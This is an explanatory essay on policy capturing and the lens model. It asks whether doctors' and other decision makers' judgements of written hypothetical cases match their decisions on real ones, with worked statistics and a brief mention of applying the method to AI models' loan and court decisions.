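# Do hypothetical cases reveal how decisions are made on real ones?

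## What does it mean for a hypothetical case to reveal a decision policy?

Researchers who want to know how doctors, judges, employers or AI models make decisions often give them hypothetical cases, whose answers nobody will act on. Real decisions are hard to experiment on because patients differ in dozens of ways at once, two judges seldom hear the same defendant, and a mistake can damage someone's health or deprive them of liberty. Written cases are cheap to produce, a hundred people can answer the same one, and a bad answer harms no one. But researchers usually want to know the rule a person follows on real cases, and a written case gives them only that person's answer to a hypothetical one.

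For example, a doctor in a rheumatology clinic examines a patient with rheumatoid arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints, and rates how active the disease is from 0 to 100. Some weeks later, the same doctor rates the disease again from a form listing that patient's findings, such as pain level and length of morning stiffness, without seeing the patient. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983), in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I*, compared ratings of this kind and found a correlation of +0.901.

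A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to +1, how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is +1 if the points all lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling line, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. A correlation of +0.901 is high, but it would be just as high if every rating on the form were ten points above the matching clinic rating. It also doesn't show how the doctor arrived at the ratings. The doctor may have based the clinic ratings on swollen joints and the form ratings on pain, and the two would still correlate if the patients with the most swollen joints happened to be in the most pain.

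A decision policy is the rule, stated or not, by which a person or system turns the features of a case into a decision. A cue is one feature on which the decision may depend, such as a swollen joint or a prior conviction. People can follow a policy without being able to state it. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II* (1983), Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues had two rheumatologists judge real and paper patients. Only three cues were needed to account for over 94% of the variation in the judgements. The doctors' policies differed markedly from each other and from what each doctor believed he or she was doing. According to *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (1990), a review by Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, the two doctors worked in the same department, shared the same patients and held similar beliefs about how they judged them, but one put great weight on the patient's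 own overall assessment and the other ignored it.

### Kinds of case

In a real case the decision takes effect, so a patient gets the drug or a defendant goes to prison. Reconstructed cases, such as the arthritis forms, reproduce the recorded facts of real cases so that researchers can compare the new decisions with the original ones. In a constructed case the researcher chooses the features or has a computer generate them, so there is no earlier decision to compare with. Both kinds often take the form of a vignette, a short written description used to elicit a judgement. A paper patient is a patient presented as a written set of clinical findings. A standardised patient is an actor trained to present the same illness to every doctor. The actor's case is still hypothetical because nobody's health depends on the decision, but a doctor who cannot tell the actor from real patients has no reason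 to treat it as a test.

Even a careful reconstruction of a case leaves out the examination. In the clinic, a doctor has to find a swollen joint before deciding how much it matters, whereas the form already lists it. Kirwan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it separates judgement from observation and lets every doctor judge identical material. But it also means that a doctor's answers on the form can't reveal a tendency to overlook stiff wrists in the clinic.

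Researchers who invent cases, unlike those who rely on records, can separate cues that tend to go together in real life. Older patients have more illnesses, for example, and defendants charged with serious offences may also have longer records. Cue intercorrelation is the degree to which cues rise and fall together across a set of cases. A factorial design removes it by combining the cues so that they are uncorrelated. The Brunswik Society's *Clinical Judgement Analysis*, Clare Harries's report of a 2002 meeting in Leeds, describes a study of chest pain that did roughly this. To find out how a patient's age affects a doctor's decision, the researchers made age independent of the other features and spread ages from middle to old more evenly than they occur among real patients. Harries observes that this loses the natural pattern of information. Representative design keeps that pattern by choosing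 cases that match those met in practice.

### Capturing a policy from judgements

Asking doctors to describe their decision policies has been a poor way to learn them. Kirwan and colleagues report that the policies rheumatologists described, even after making all their judgements, explained 34% of the variation in those judgements. Equations derived from the judgements explained 88% when tested on new patients. The doctors may have lacked insight into their own policies, but *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, lists two other explanations for such a gap. The judge may be inconsistent, or the analyst may have measured different features from the ones the judge perceived.

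Policy capturing infers the policy from many judgements instead. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, illustrate the steps with a postal survey in which Dhami and Ayton asked 81 British judges to make bail decisions. The researchers first chose nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community, by reading the legal guidelines, interviewing judges and sitting in on hearings. They then wrote 41 hypothetical cases that varied on those cues but shared the same background, and every judge decided all of them. Seven of the cases were duplicates, and the researchers used seven others only to test the inferred policy.

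The next step is to fit an equation to each person's judgements:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

J is the judgement, x₁ to xₖ are the values of the k cues in the case, b₀ is the starting level, and e is the part of the judgement that the rest of the equation doesn't account for. A computer chooses the b's to bring the equation as close as possible to all the judgements, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Statisticians call this regression, and for yes-or-no decisions they use a related form that yields a probability.

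Suppose the equation for one invented doctor is severity = 10 + 5 × swollen joints + 3 × pain. A patient with four swollen joints and a pain score of 6 gets a predicted severity of 10 + 20 + 18 = 48. If the doctor wrote down 52, then e, the difference, is 4. The 5 and the 3 are cue weights, which measure how much the judgement changes when one cue increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. One more swollen joint therefore adds five points if the patient's pain stays the same. In *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*, Lane, Murphy and Marques (1982) argue for measuring a cue's importance this way rather than by several alternatives, because such weights should not change when the correlations between the cues do.

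Weights can still mislead when cues are correlated. In Hoffman's (1960) example from *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, one cue correlates 0.4 with the judgement, a second does not correlate with it at all, and the two cues correlate about 0.71 with each other. Regression on standardised scores gives the second cue a weight of −0.57, and would do so even if the judge had never seen it. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* warns against counting a cue as used just because its weight is statistically significant, since significance also depends on how many cases and cues the researcher supplied.

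An equation with many cues can fit chance patterns in a small set of judgements and then predict new judgements poorly. A researcher therefore fits the equation on some cases and tests whether it predicts the judge's answers on others. Hoffman did this with two people who estimated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. The correlations between equation and judgement, after a correction for chance fit, were 0.948 and 0.829. On new cases they were 0.937 and 0.837, so almost none of the fit was due to chance.

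The duplicates measure consistency, which is how closely a decision maker's repeated judgements of the same case agree, and it is never perfect. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV*, Kirwan and Currey gave seven rheumatologists the same 50 paper patients twice, a year apart, and the two sets of judgements correlated 0.70. Judgements of duplicates on a single occasion correlated 0.76. Any comparison of paper with clinic needs a baseline like these, measured on the same kind of task. If a doctor's ratings of two identical paper cases correlate 0.76, then a correlation of 0.76 between paper and clinic ratings is no evidence that using paper changed the judgements.

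The same allowance for inconsistency applies to the equation. Hoffman divides the correlation between equation and judgements by the square root of the judge's consistency. For one of his two judges, 0.948 / √0.876 comes out slightly above 1, so the weighted sum left only the judge's inconsistency unexplained. For the other, 0.829 / √0.836 is about 0.91, so the weighted sum captured about 82% of the judge's stable variation (0.91 squared) and missed roughly 18%.

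### The lens model

Policy capturing is based on the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe perception, building on an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people cannot perceive tomorrow's weather or another person's intelligence directly, so they rely on cues, each of which is fallible. The model is drawn as a diagram with the cues in a column in the middle. The criterion, or true state of affairs, is on the left, with a line to each cue showing how strongly that cue is related to it. The judgement is on the right, with a line from each cue showing how strongly the judgement is related to that cue. Lines also join the cues to one another, because they are correlated. The diagram resembles rays that spread from an object and come together again behind a lens.

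Kenneth Hammond extended this idea from perception to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists had judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to an inkblot test, and each patient had also taken a standard IQ test. The median clinician's judgements correlated 0.47 with the test scores. Hammond then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgements of the other 39. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the median correlation between predicted and actual judgements was 0.85. The equations predicted the clinicians' judgements much better than those judgements predicted IQ, which is possible because a captured policy describes how someone judges, and a judge can be consistently wrong.

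Hammond's patients were real and had real scores, so he could draw both sides of the lens. An invented patient has no true score, which leaves only the right-hand side, the lines from the cues to the judgements. To compare hypothetical with real decisions, a researcher has to draw those lines twice, once for judgements made on paper and once for judgements made in practice from the same cues. In the strict sense, a hypothetical case reveals a decision policy when the two sets of lines match.

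### Prediction and thought

Hoffman showed why an equation that fits a doctor's judgements well does not prove that the doctor adds up weighted cues in his or her head. If a judge's answers fit the rule J = X + Y, and X + Y is never negative, they fit J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY) equally well, because the expression under the root is (X + Y)². The first formula is a simple sum and the second involves squaring, multiplying and taking a root, but no record of those judgements can show which one the judge used. The formulas give different answers when X + Y is negative, because the square root here is never negative, so whether the difference matters in practice depends on whether such cases occur.

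Hoffman called an equation of this kind a paramorphic representation, a term he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so knowing a sample's formula is not enough to tell which of the two it is.

Hoffman also described a psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist gave a long account of the method, in which some scores counted only in pairs and extreme values counted for more than middling ones. Hoffman used an equation built to that description, and it correlated 0.88 with the ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. He was careful not to make much of a single person, and the result does not prove that the psychologist was merely adding, but it does show that a simple equation can predict the judgements of someone who sincerely reports a complicated method.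 Dhami and Mumpower point to later work in which rules that may stop at a single cue also described people's judgements successfully, and they quote Hammond's late admission that he had overemphasised regression. *Man vs Model of Man* reports that, on one diagnostic task, models of clinicians were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves, including on cases not used to build the models.

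Researchers can compare hypothetical and real cases without explaining the thinking behind the judgements. They need to know only whether judgements respond to the cues in the same way in both settings, and they can find that out by comparing the weights. The risk is that two rules that gave the same answers on every case used to fit the equation may give different answers on cases unlike those.

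### Four kinds of agreement

Someone who says that hypothetical cases predict real decisions may be making any of four claims:

- The decision maker gives the same answer to the same case. A patient deciding whether to trust a doctor's advice by post needs this.
- The average is the same, for instance the share of defendants refused bail. This is enough for planning how many prison places to build.
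- The ranking of decision makers is the same, so that the strictest judge on paper is also the strictest in court. Anyone who uses test cases to pick out doctors for retraining relies on it.
- The cue weights are the same. Whoever wants to know what a defendant's race does to a bail decision needs this claim, and the others are no substitute.

An invented example shows how they differ. Doctors A and B rate the severity of four patients from 0 to 10. The first two patients have one swollen joint each, with pain scores of 1 and 3. The other two have three swollen joints each, also with pain scores of 1 and 3. In the clinic, A's rating is always twice the number of swollen joints, so A gives 2, 2, 6 and 6. B always adds 2 to that, giving 4, 4, 8 and 8. The average of all eight ratings is 5. Each row of the table shows a different way the two doctors might rate the same patients on paper.

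| What changes on paper | A's ratings | B's ratings | Same answers? | Same average? | Same ranking? | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both add 1 point | 3, 3, 7, 7 | 5, 5, 9, 9 | No | No (6) | Yes | Yes |
| A adds 2 points, B subtracts 2 | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both go by pain instead of joints | 2, 6, 2, 6 | 4, 8, 4, 8 | For two patients of four | Yes | Yes | No |
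| Both go by pain, and only the first and last patients take part | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the top row, each doctor's paper ratings correlate perfectly with the clinic ratings, although none of them are equal. The bottom row matters most for the studies discussed later. The doctors behave as they do in the row above, but the two patients whose joints and pain diverge are left out. Among the remaining patients, the cues are perfectly correlated, the paper and clinic answers all match, and no regression could detect that the doctors have switched from one cue to the other.

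Averages have their own weakness, because they depend on the cases in the set as well as on the policy. If the paper set had one patient with one swollen joint and three patients with three swollen joints each, doctor A's average would rise from 4 to 5 even though A's policy hadn't changed.

The same separations appear in real data. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) applied policy capturing to AI language models, using records of past decisions as the standard. Five models classified 600 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks. The models agreed with the record on 44% to 54% of applicants, but the share they called good ranged from 5.5% to 68%. Because half the applicants were recorded as good, a model that calls nearly everyone a bad risk will still match the record about half the time. The models' weights scored between −0.25 and +0.06 on a measure where 1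 means the same pattern as the bank's and 0 means no relation to it.

Weller and Barkett also ran ten models on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. The match in weights ranged from −0.21 to +0.84, and across models and ways of prompting them, it correlated 0.85 with the match in answers. A researcher who measured only the answers on these cases would therefore have had a fair idea of which models weighed the facts as the court did. On the loan cases the correlation was 0.77, but it fell to 0.36 when one model was left out.

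## Do doctors judge written patients as they judge the same patients in person?

The arthritis forms grew out of a survey in which Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge, Joyce and Currey asked a fifth of British rheumatologists how important various measures of disease activity were. Opinions differed widely about all of them, according to *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I*. But the findings a doctor considers important may not be the ones that sway that doctor's decisions, so the researchers developed paper patients to study the decisions instead.

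Kirwan and colleagues' 1990 review describes a paper patient as having a fixed part, which sets the scene and is the same in every case, and a variable part, which lists the clinical findings. The researchers checked the method by comparing clinic ratings with paper ratings made some weeks later, and found the correlation of +0.901. The review includes a plot, described as typical, with a correlation of 0.9, but neither the review nor the abstract of the original study gives the number of doctors or patients. The number of patients affects how precise the correlation is. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 is about 0.76 to 0.96 with 20 patients and about 0.85 to 0.93 with 100.

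A correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for sizeable differences on individual patients. Suppose a doctor's ratings in each setting have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 100-point scale. Predictions of the paper ratings from the clinic ones would then typically be wrong by about nine points. If the doctor's patients were more alike, so that their clinic ratings varied half as much, the predictions would still be wrong by about nine points, but the correlation would fall to about 0.72. A clinic whose patients range from those in remission to those who can barely walk will therefore tend to produce a higher correlation than one whose patients are all moderately ill.

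After a wait of some weeks, the doctors were less likely to remember their first ratings, although they may still recognise a memorable patient from a form. The wait also leaves time for a doctor's policy to change. This is probably a small problem for experienced rheumatologists, because their judgements of the same paper patients a year apart agreed almost as well as judgements made on one occasion. It could matter more for doctors in training. Kirwan and colleagues mention a trainee in general practice whose policy shifted over six months until it resembled her trainer's.

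The design also made the two ratings more likely to agree, because the written cases used the observations made in the clinic. If someone had miscounted a patient's swollen joints, the written case included the same error, which could affect both ratings.

### How inconsistency limits agreement

Even a doctor who follows exactly the same policy in the clinic and on paper won't reach a correlation of 1, because people don't give identical answers when they judge the same case twice. Kirwan, Bellamy and colleagues measured this inconsistency when they compared rheumatologists in Britain and Canada in 1983. Repeated judgements correlated 0.952, while judgements of real patients correlated 0.853 with judgements of the equivalent paper patients. Judgements from the two centres correlated 0.860.

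To see how inconsistency lowers a correlation, think of each rating as the sum of a stable part, which the doctor would reproduce every time, and a random part, which changes from one occasion to the next. Consistency is then the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the stable part. If the random parts in the clinic are unrelated to those on paper, then:

r = stable correlation × √(rel₁ × rel₂)

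Here r is the correlation the researcher observes, and rel₁ and rel₂ are the doctor's consistency in the clinic and on paper. If both are 0.81, then √(0.81 × 0.81) = 0.81, and two identical policies will produce a correlation of about 0.81. Rearranging the formula gives the correction for inconsistency:

stable correlation = r / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Hoffman's correction has only one consistency figure under the square root because he compared a judge with an equation, which always gives the same answer to the same case.

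For the British and Canadian comparison, r is 0.853 and the consistency of paper judgements is 0.952. The correction also needs the consistency of judgements of real patients, which is much harder to measure. A doctor can't easily examine the same person twice as if for the first time, and the illness may change between visits. The result depends on what one assumes:

| Assumed consistency in the clinic | Highest correlation to expect from one unchanged policy | Corrected correlation |
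|---|---|---|
| 0.952, the same as on paper | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

If doctors' judgements of real patients are as repeatable as their judgements of written ones, the corrected correlation is about 0.90, and inconsistency explains only part of the gap between the two settings. If they are only as repeatable as judgements of the duplicates in the year-long study of rheumatologists, where repeatability was 0.76, inconsistency explains the whole gap.

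A drug trial in the 1990 review gives some reason to think that judgements of real patients contain random error. Four physicians rated, from 0 to 3, how much 56 patients had benefited from an anti-inflammatory drug or a placebo. The researchers fitted an equation to each physician's ratings and replaced the ratings with the equation's predictions. The average rating for the drug rose from 1.92 to 2.03, while the average for the placebo stayed at 1.05. Kirwan and colleagues attribute the clearer difference to removing each physician's inconsistency. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't provide the consistency figure that the formula needs.

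The correction can also overestimate the correlation. If a passing mood led a doctor to rate a patient too harshly in the clinic, and the doctor then recognised the patient on paper and repeated the rating, the random parts of the two ratings would be related. The observed correlation would already be too high, and the formula would raise it further.

A researcher who ignores inconsistency may mistake it for a change of policy. In *Clinical judgement analysis—practical application in rheumatoid arthritis*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1983) found that some rheumatologists applied their policies so inconsistently that they disagreed with colleagues whose underlying policies were similar.

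On the other hand, the correlation of 0.853 between judgements of real and paper patients doesn't rule out that a doctor used different policies for the two. Judgements from the British and Canadian centres correlated slightly more, at 0.860, yet Kirwan and colleagues cite that comparison among the studies in which expert judges differed markedly over identical data.

### Did the doctors keep the same weights?

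A researcher can test for a change of policy directly by fitting one equation to a doctor's ratings from both settings and allowing the cue weights to differ. With two cues, it looks like this:

J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + P × (c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂) + e

P is 0 for a rating made in the clinic and 1 for a rating made on paper, so the b's describe the doctor's policy in the clinic and the c's describe what changes on paper. If x₁ is the number of swollen joints, b₁ is 5 and c₁ is −3, then one more swollen joint adds five points to the rating in the clinic and only two on paper. The researcher can conclude that the weights are the same only if c₁ and c₂ are close to zero and the study has enough patients to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

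In the 1983 study of two rheumatologists, both doctors judged real patients as well as paper ones. Kirwan and colleagues analysed each set of judgements with equations that explained over 94% of the variation. These data could show whether each doctor weighted information the same way for real and paper patients, but the abstract doesn't report that comparison.

The 1990 review doesn't report that comparison either. It shows how much five findings contributed to each doctor's judgements: the articular index (a score for the state of the joints), functional capacity, pain, morning stiffness and the patient's own overall assessment. According to Kirwan and colleagues, these results came from 50 paper patients, so the contrast between a doctor who relied on the patient's overall assessment and one who ignored it describes how they judged on paper. The contrast may well hold in their clinic,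 since their assessments of certain real patients did differ systematically. The published correlations don't prove it, though, because arthritis findings tend to go together, and a doctor could rely on different findings in clinic and on paper and still rank most patients in the same order.

The 94% figure measures how well an equation reproduces the judgements to which the researchers fitted it, so it doesn't show whether doctors judge written patients as they judge the same patients in person. One equation could fit a doctor's clinic ratings almost perfectly, and another could fit the paper ratings almost perfectly, even if the weights in the two equations were quite different.

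A later study, Kirwan and Currey's *Analysis of clinical judgment helps to improve agreement*, shows that researchers can capture doctors' policies in an ordinary clinic. Three rheumatologists were trying to coordinate their assessments. For three months they judged their outpatients as usual while the researchers collected the judgements and the clinical data. The researchers then calculated each doctor's policy and displayed all three in the clinic rooms. Over the next three months, a computer also showed the doctors what each policy implied for every patient.

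Before the display, the judgements predicted for one pair of doctors correlated 0.54. Afterwards, those predicted for two of the doctors correlated 0.99. These predictions came from equations, which are perfectly consistent, so the doctors' own ratings presumably agreed less closely than 0.99. The study shows that cue weights can be estimated from judgements of real patients, and that they can change substantially in three months. Anyone comparing them with weights from paper patients should therefore collect both sets of judgements close together, before the doctors see any results.

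### Why asking the doctors is not enough

Rheumatologists described their own judgement policies poorly, so simply asking doctors whether they judge written patients as they judge real ones is not a reliable way to find out. Some rheumatologists gave each finding a weight, and others wrote detailed accounts of how they used each one. Kirwan and colleagues report that the stated weights explained only about 40% of the variation in judgements and did no better than equal weights.

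Equations did much better, explaining 73% of the variation in one study of 89 rheumatologists. They explained 88% on new patients, which is odd because equations usually predict new cases less well than the ones used to build them. The 88% may come from a smaller or more consistent group of doctors. Either way, it shows that a policy inferred from one set of patients can predict judgements of another set, but not whether a policy inferred on paper predicts judgements in the clinic.

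Doctors' descriptions of their own rules can mislead even when they fit fairly well, as happened with two doctors who diagnosed otitis media, an infection or inflammation of the middle ear. The rule inferred for the first doctor was to diagnose the disease if the eardrum was red, and it fitted 91% of the judgements. The rule inferred for the second was to diagnose it if the eardrum was red, pink or injected (with visibly swollen blood vessels), and it fitted 88%. The rules the doctors described for themselves were more elaborate and fitted 87% and 84%. But the described rules implied that the doctors would agree on about 80% of patients, while the inferred rules implied agreement on only 58%. If the doctors had only discussed their methods, they would have greatly overestimated how often they agreed.

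Discussion didn't help another pair of clinicians, who wanted to choose patients for an arthritis trial in the same way. Their judgements of 90 paper patients correlated 0.63. After they talked through their decisions for an hour, their judgements of 30 more patients correlated 0.64. They then spent an hour looking at graphs of the policies inferred from each clinician's judgements, and the correlation for another 60 patients was 0.76. Kirwan and colleagues take this as support for showing people their policies rather than only the results of their decisions. With two people and so few patients, however, the rise from 0.64 to 0.76 could easily be chance. The clinic study with three rheumatologists is better evidence for the same idea because the change there was much larger.

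### Ear infections and urine tests

*Antibiotic use in otitis media* (Chaput de Saintonge and Hathaway, 1981) was a harder test of paper patients, with general practitioners. Its aim was to find a way to compare how doctors prescribe. Earlier studies had found that between 25% and 90% of cases received antibiotics, but nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the doctors and how much from their patients. Seven general practitioners took part in the pilot study, which recruited 48 patients over three weeks.

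The researchers made two paper versions of each patient, one with the doctor's own description of the ear and the other with a photograph instead. The doctors' later diagnoses from these versions agreed significantly with the ones they had made in person, and their decisions to prescribe antibiotics also agreed well. "Significantly" here means that the agreement was greater than chance would readily produce, a much lower standard than close agreement. Looking back in 1990, Kirwan and colleagues call the result reasonable but less good than the one for arthritis.

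A doctor who writes that an eardrum is red and bulging has already interpreted much of what they saw, and may repeat the diagnosis when they read the written description. A photograph makes the doctor interpret the ear again, though from a flat picture and without a child who moves or cries. If agreement with the original diagnosis were much better for the description than for the photograph, that would suggest that the description did better because it contained the doctor's earlier interpretation. The abstract gives no separate figures for the two versions.

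The study was also too small to compare cue weights. With 48 patients among seven doctors, each doctor had about seven, which is too few to estimate that doctor's weights for several cues dependably.

The doctors' judgements differed significantly on patients whom their colleagues had seen, and Chaput de Saintonge and Hathaway traced the disagreement to five or six cases. The other forty or so apparently caused little disagreement. A doctor could switch from one cue to another and still agree on the easy cases, so a study meant to detect such a change of policy needs plenty of patients like those five or six.

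Researchers nevertheless drew quite strong conclusions about medical practice from policies inferred for ear infections. One study compared the inferred policies of 27 general practitioners with the criteria published drug trials had used to admit patients. Half of the doctors would have disagreed with the diagnosis in most of the patients the trials would have accepted. Kirwan and colleagues conclude that such doctors could hardly have known how to use the trial results. If the policies came from paper cases, that conclusion depends on the doctors applying the same policies to real patients, and the evidence for this was weaker for ear infections than for arthritis.

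In the last comparison in the review, Rovner, Rothert and colleagues used structured cases of urinary tract infection to study which tests 98 family practitioners order. The model's predictions correlated 0.74 with the choices observed in practice. In one respect this goes further than the arthritis work, because the researchers compared predictions with what doctors did rather than with a rating. Unlike giving a rating, ordering a urine culture requires the doctor to send off a sample and someone to pay for the test.

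But the study was unpublished when Kirwan and colleagues cited it, and their brief account omits what the correlation of 0.74 was calculated across. If it was calculated across doctors, it would mean that doctors who were predicted to order many tests did tend to order many. If it was calculated across tests, much of it could arise because nearly all doctors order certain tests and hardly any order others. The predictions accounted for about 55% of the variation in observed choices (0.74 squared). Nobody can tell how much of the other 45% reflects a difference between paper and practice without knowing how consistently doctors order tests.

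### What a paper patient removes

In the clinic, a doctor watches the patient walk in, presses the joints, asks how long the stiffness lasts and decides whether to ask again when the answer is vague. In a written case, someone else has already chosen which findings to list and given each a definite value. A doctor who usually stops asking questions after two clear signs sees all the listed findings at once, and one who pays attention to a patient's colour or tone of voice can't do so unless the case describes it.

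The correlation of about 0.9 for arthritis is evidence that these losses had little effect on the ratings. If the doctors had relied heavily on something missing from the forms and unrelated to the listed findings, their paper ratings should have matched their clinic ratings much less closely. But the forms could still have left out something important that tends to accompany the listed findings. A patient in severe pain probably also looks unwell, so a doctor who judged by appearance in the clinic could judge by the pain score on paper and give nearly the same rating.

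Rheumatology also suited the method. Kirwan and colleagues observe that rheumatologists often work with numbers, and that a printed case may look much like their usual hospital records. General practitioners take in a great deal of information within a few minutes, much of it visual, and have to make many decisions quickly. Those who took part in the ear infection work generally did not find the paper patients very lifelike, although they rated the policies inferred from these cases as credible. One response was that the methods were "totally artificial and invalid".

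The task was also simple, because doctors rated disease activity from findings that were all available together and did not have to decide what to find out next. Kirwan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had so far used their method only for one-step decisions like this, and they leave open whether it would work for diagnosis in several stages, where each answer determines the next question. A rating also does not commit the doctor to any action. Two doctors may both rate a patient's disease activity at 60 out of 100 but disagree about whether to start a drug with serious side effects.

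Later researchers have restored some of what the forms remove. At the 2002 meeting in Leeds, a team from University College London described computer-based cases of chest discomfort in which doctors had to collect the information themselves, as they would in a consultation. The doctors could choose what to ask, but the computer still answered every question clearly, and they could not physically examine the patient.

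Kirwan told the same meeting that researchers have to validate each set of paper cases separately, so his results for arthritis don't show that paper cases about chest pain or suicide risk are valid. A lack of funding may explain why such checks are often missing. According to the Brunswik Society's report of the meeting, the chest pain team and a team studying how psychiatric nurses judge suicide risk had both applied for money to analyse judgements of real cases as well as hypothetical ones, but the funders paid only for the hypothetical cases.

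## Can different policies give the same answers?

A rheumatologist may judge real patients by their swollen joints and hypothetical patients by their pain, yet the two policies may produce similar ratings. How similar depends on how strongly swelling and pain are correlated, and can be calculated.

### Two policies in one clinic

Suppose a doctor follows policy A in the clinic and policy B on paper:

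A: rating = 0.8 × joints + 0.2 × pain

B: rating = 0.2 × joints + 0.8 × pain

Joints and pain are standardised scores, so 1 means one standard deviation above the average patient and −1 means one below. A patient who scores 1 on both gets a rating of 1 under either policy. A patient with badly swollen joints but little pain scores 1 on joints and −1 on pain, and gets a rating of 0.6 under A and −0.6 under B.

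The correlation between the two sets of ratings is their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, and the covariance between the two scores equals their correlation, ρ. Multiplying out the policies gives:

covariance of A and B = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 + ρ(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.32 + 0.68ρ

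variance of A = 0.8² + 0.2² + 2ρ(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.68 + 0.32ρ

B has the same variance as A, so the correlation between their ratings is:

r = (0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

For any number of cues, statisticians write the same calculation as:

r = w_A′Rw_B / √(w_A′Rw_A × w_B′Rw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two lists of weights, and R is the table of correlations among the cues. The prime mark turns a column of weights into a row, so each product is a single number.

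| Correlation between joints and pain | Correlation between ratings under A and B | Same yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 66% |
| −0.5 | −0.04 | 49% |

The last column gives the share of decisions that would match if the doctor treated every patient with an above-average rating and the scores were normally distributed. This share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. Two unrelated policies would agree on 50% of patients.

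All the disagreements come from patients who are above average on one finding and below average on the other. If the findings correlate 0.9, only 14% of patients are like this, and hardly any of them are extreme. Fewer than 1 patient in 250,000 would be at least one standard deviation above average for joints and at least one below for pain. If the findings were uncorrelated, about 1 in 40 would be.

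Inconsistency makes the switch even harder to notice. Suppose the doctor's ratings have a consistency of 0.76, like the rheumatologists' ratings of duplicate patients. If the findings correlate 0.9, the correlation between the doctor's ratings in the clinic and on paper would be 0.76 if the doctor kept to policy A and 0.73 if the doctor switched to B. Even a researcher who knew that 0.76 was the right baseline would need nearly 2,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the findings were uncorrelated, the switch would lower the correlation to 0.36, and about two dozen patients would be enough.

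The switch may do little harm while the mix of patients stays the same. But if a new drug relieves pain without reducing swelling, swollen joints and pain may no longer occur together. Two policies that used to agree on 91% of patients could then agree on only 66%.

### More cues make agreement easier

Doctors usually have more than two findings to go on, which gives them more ways to reach the same rating. Suppose each patient has ten findings, and every pair of findings correlates 0.5. If a doctor relied on one finding in the clinic and a different one on paper, the two sets of ratings would correlate 0.5. If the doctor instead averaged five findings in the clinic and the other five on paper, the ratings would correlate 0.83, even though the two policies share no findings.

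Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009) extends the formula above to the general case by adding each judge's random error to the variances. Two judges agree more when the cues are more correlated, when there are more cues and when the judges' weights are more alike. They agree less when they are inconsistent or when they weight the cues very unequally. Over most of the range the paper examined, the correlation among the cues affected agreement more than the similarity of the weights did. Policies A and B are an extreme example, because their ratings can correlate 0.96 even though their weights correlate −1.

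Broomell and Budescu tested the formula on 16 keen fantasy baseball players, who estimated the worth of unnamed athletes from selected statistics. In one group, which saw four batting statistics with an average intercorrelation of 0.49, the participants' estimates correlated 0.77 with one another. In another, which saw four with an average intercorrelation of 0.74, they correlated 0.88. Across all four groups, the formula predicted correlations from 0.60 to 0.92, and the observed ones ran from 0.61 to 0.88 in the same order. The test was small, and the predictions used weights derived from the participants' own estimates, so it shows that the formula describes such judgements well but not that it can predict them without those estimates.

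### The lens model equation

Researchers who use the lens model have a standard way of splitting a correlation like this into parts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation for comparing a person's judgements with the true state of affairs, but it works equally well for one doctor's ratings of real patients and of their paper versions:

rₐ = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

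A researcher fits one equation to the clinic ratings and another to the paper ratings, using the same recorded findings in both.

- rₐ is the correlation between the clinic ratings and the paper ratings.
- R₁ is the correlation between the clinic ratings and the predictions of the equation fitted to them. R₂ is the same for paper.
- G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two equations' predictions for the same patients.
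- C is the correlation between the errors of the two equations, that is, between the parts of the ratings that they fail to predict.

R₁ and R₂ fall when a doctor is inconsistent or relies on something the researcher didn't record, such as a patient's colour. If the doctor relies on it in both settings, C rises. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 in tasks where the researcher supplied them. They take the difference as a sign that people were using information the researchers had left out.

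Suppose R₁ and R₂ are both 0.9. If the doctor keeps the same policy and C is 0, the correlation between the clinic and paper ratings is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the doctor switches from A to B and the findings have a correlation of 0.9, G is 0.96 and the correlation between the ratings is 0.78. If the doctor also remembers some of the patients, so that C is 0.2, the correlation rises by 0.2 × 0.19, or about 0.04, to 0.82. This doctor then appears slightly more faithful than one who kept the same policy and remembered no patients.

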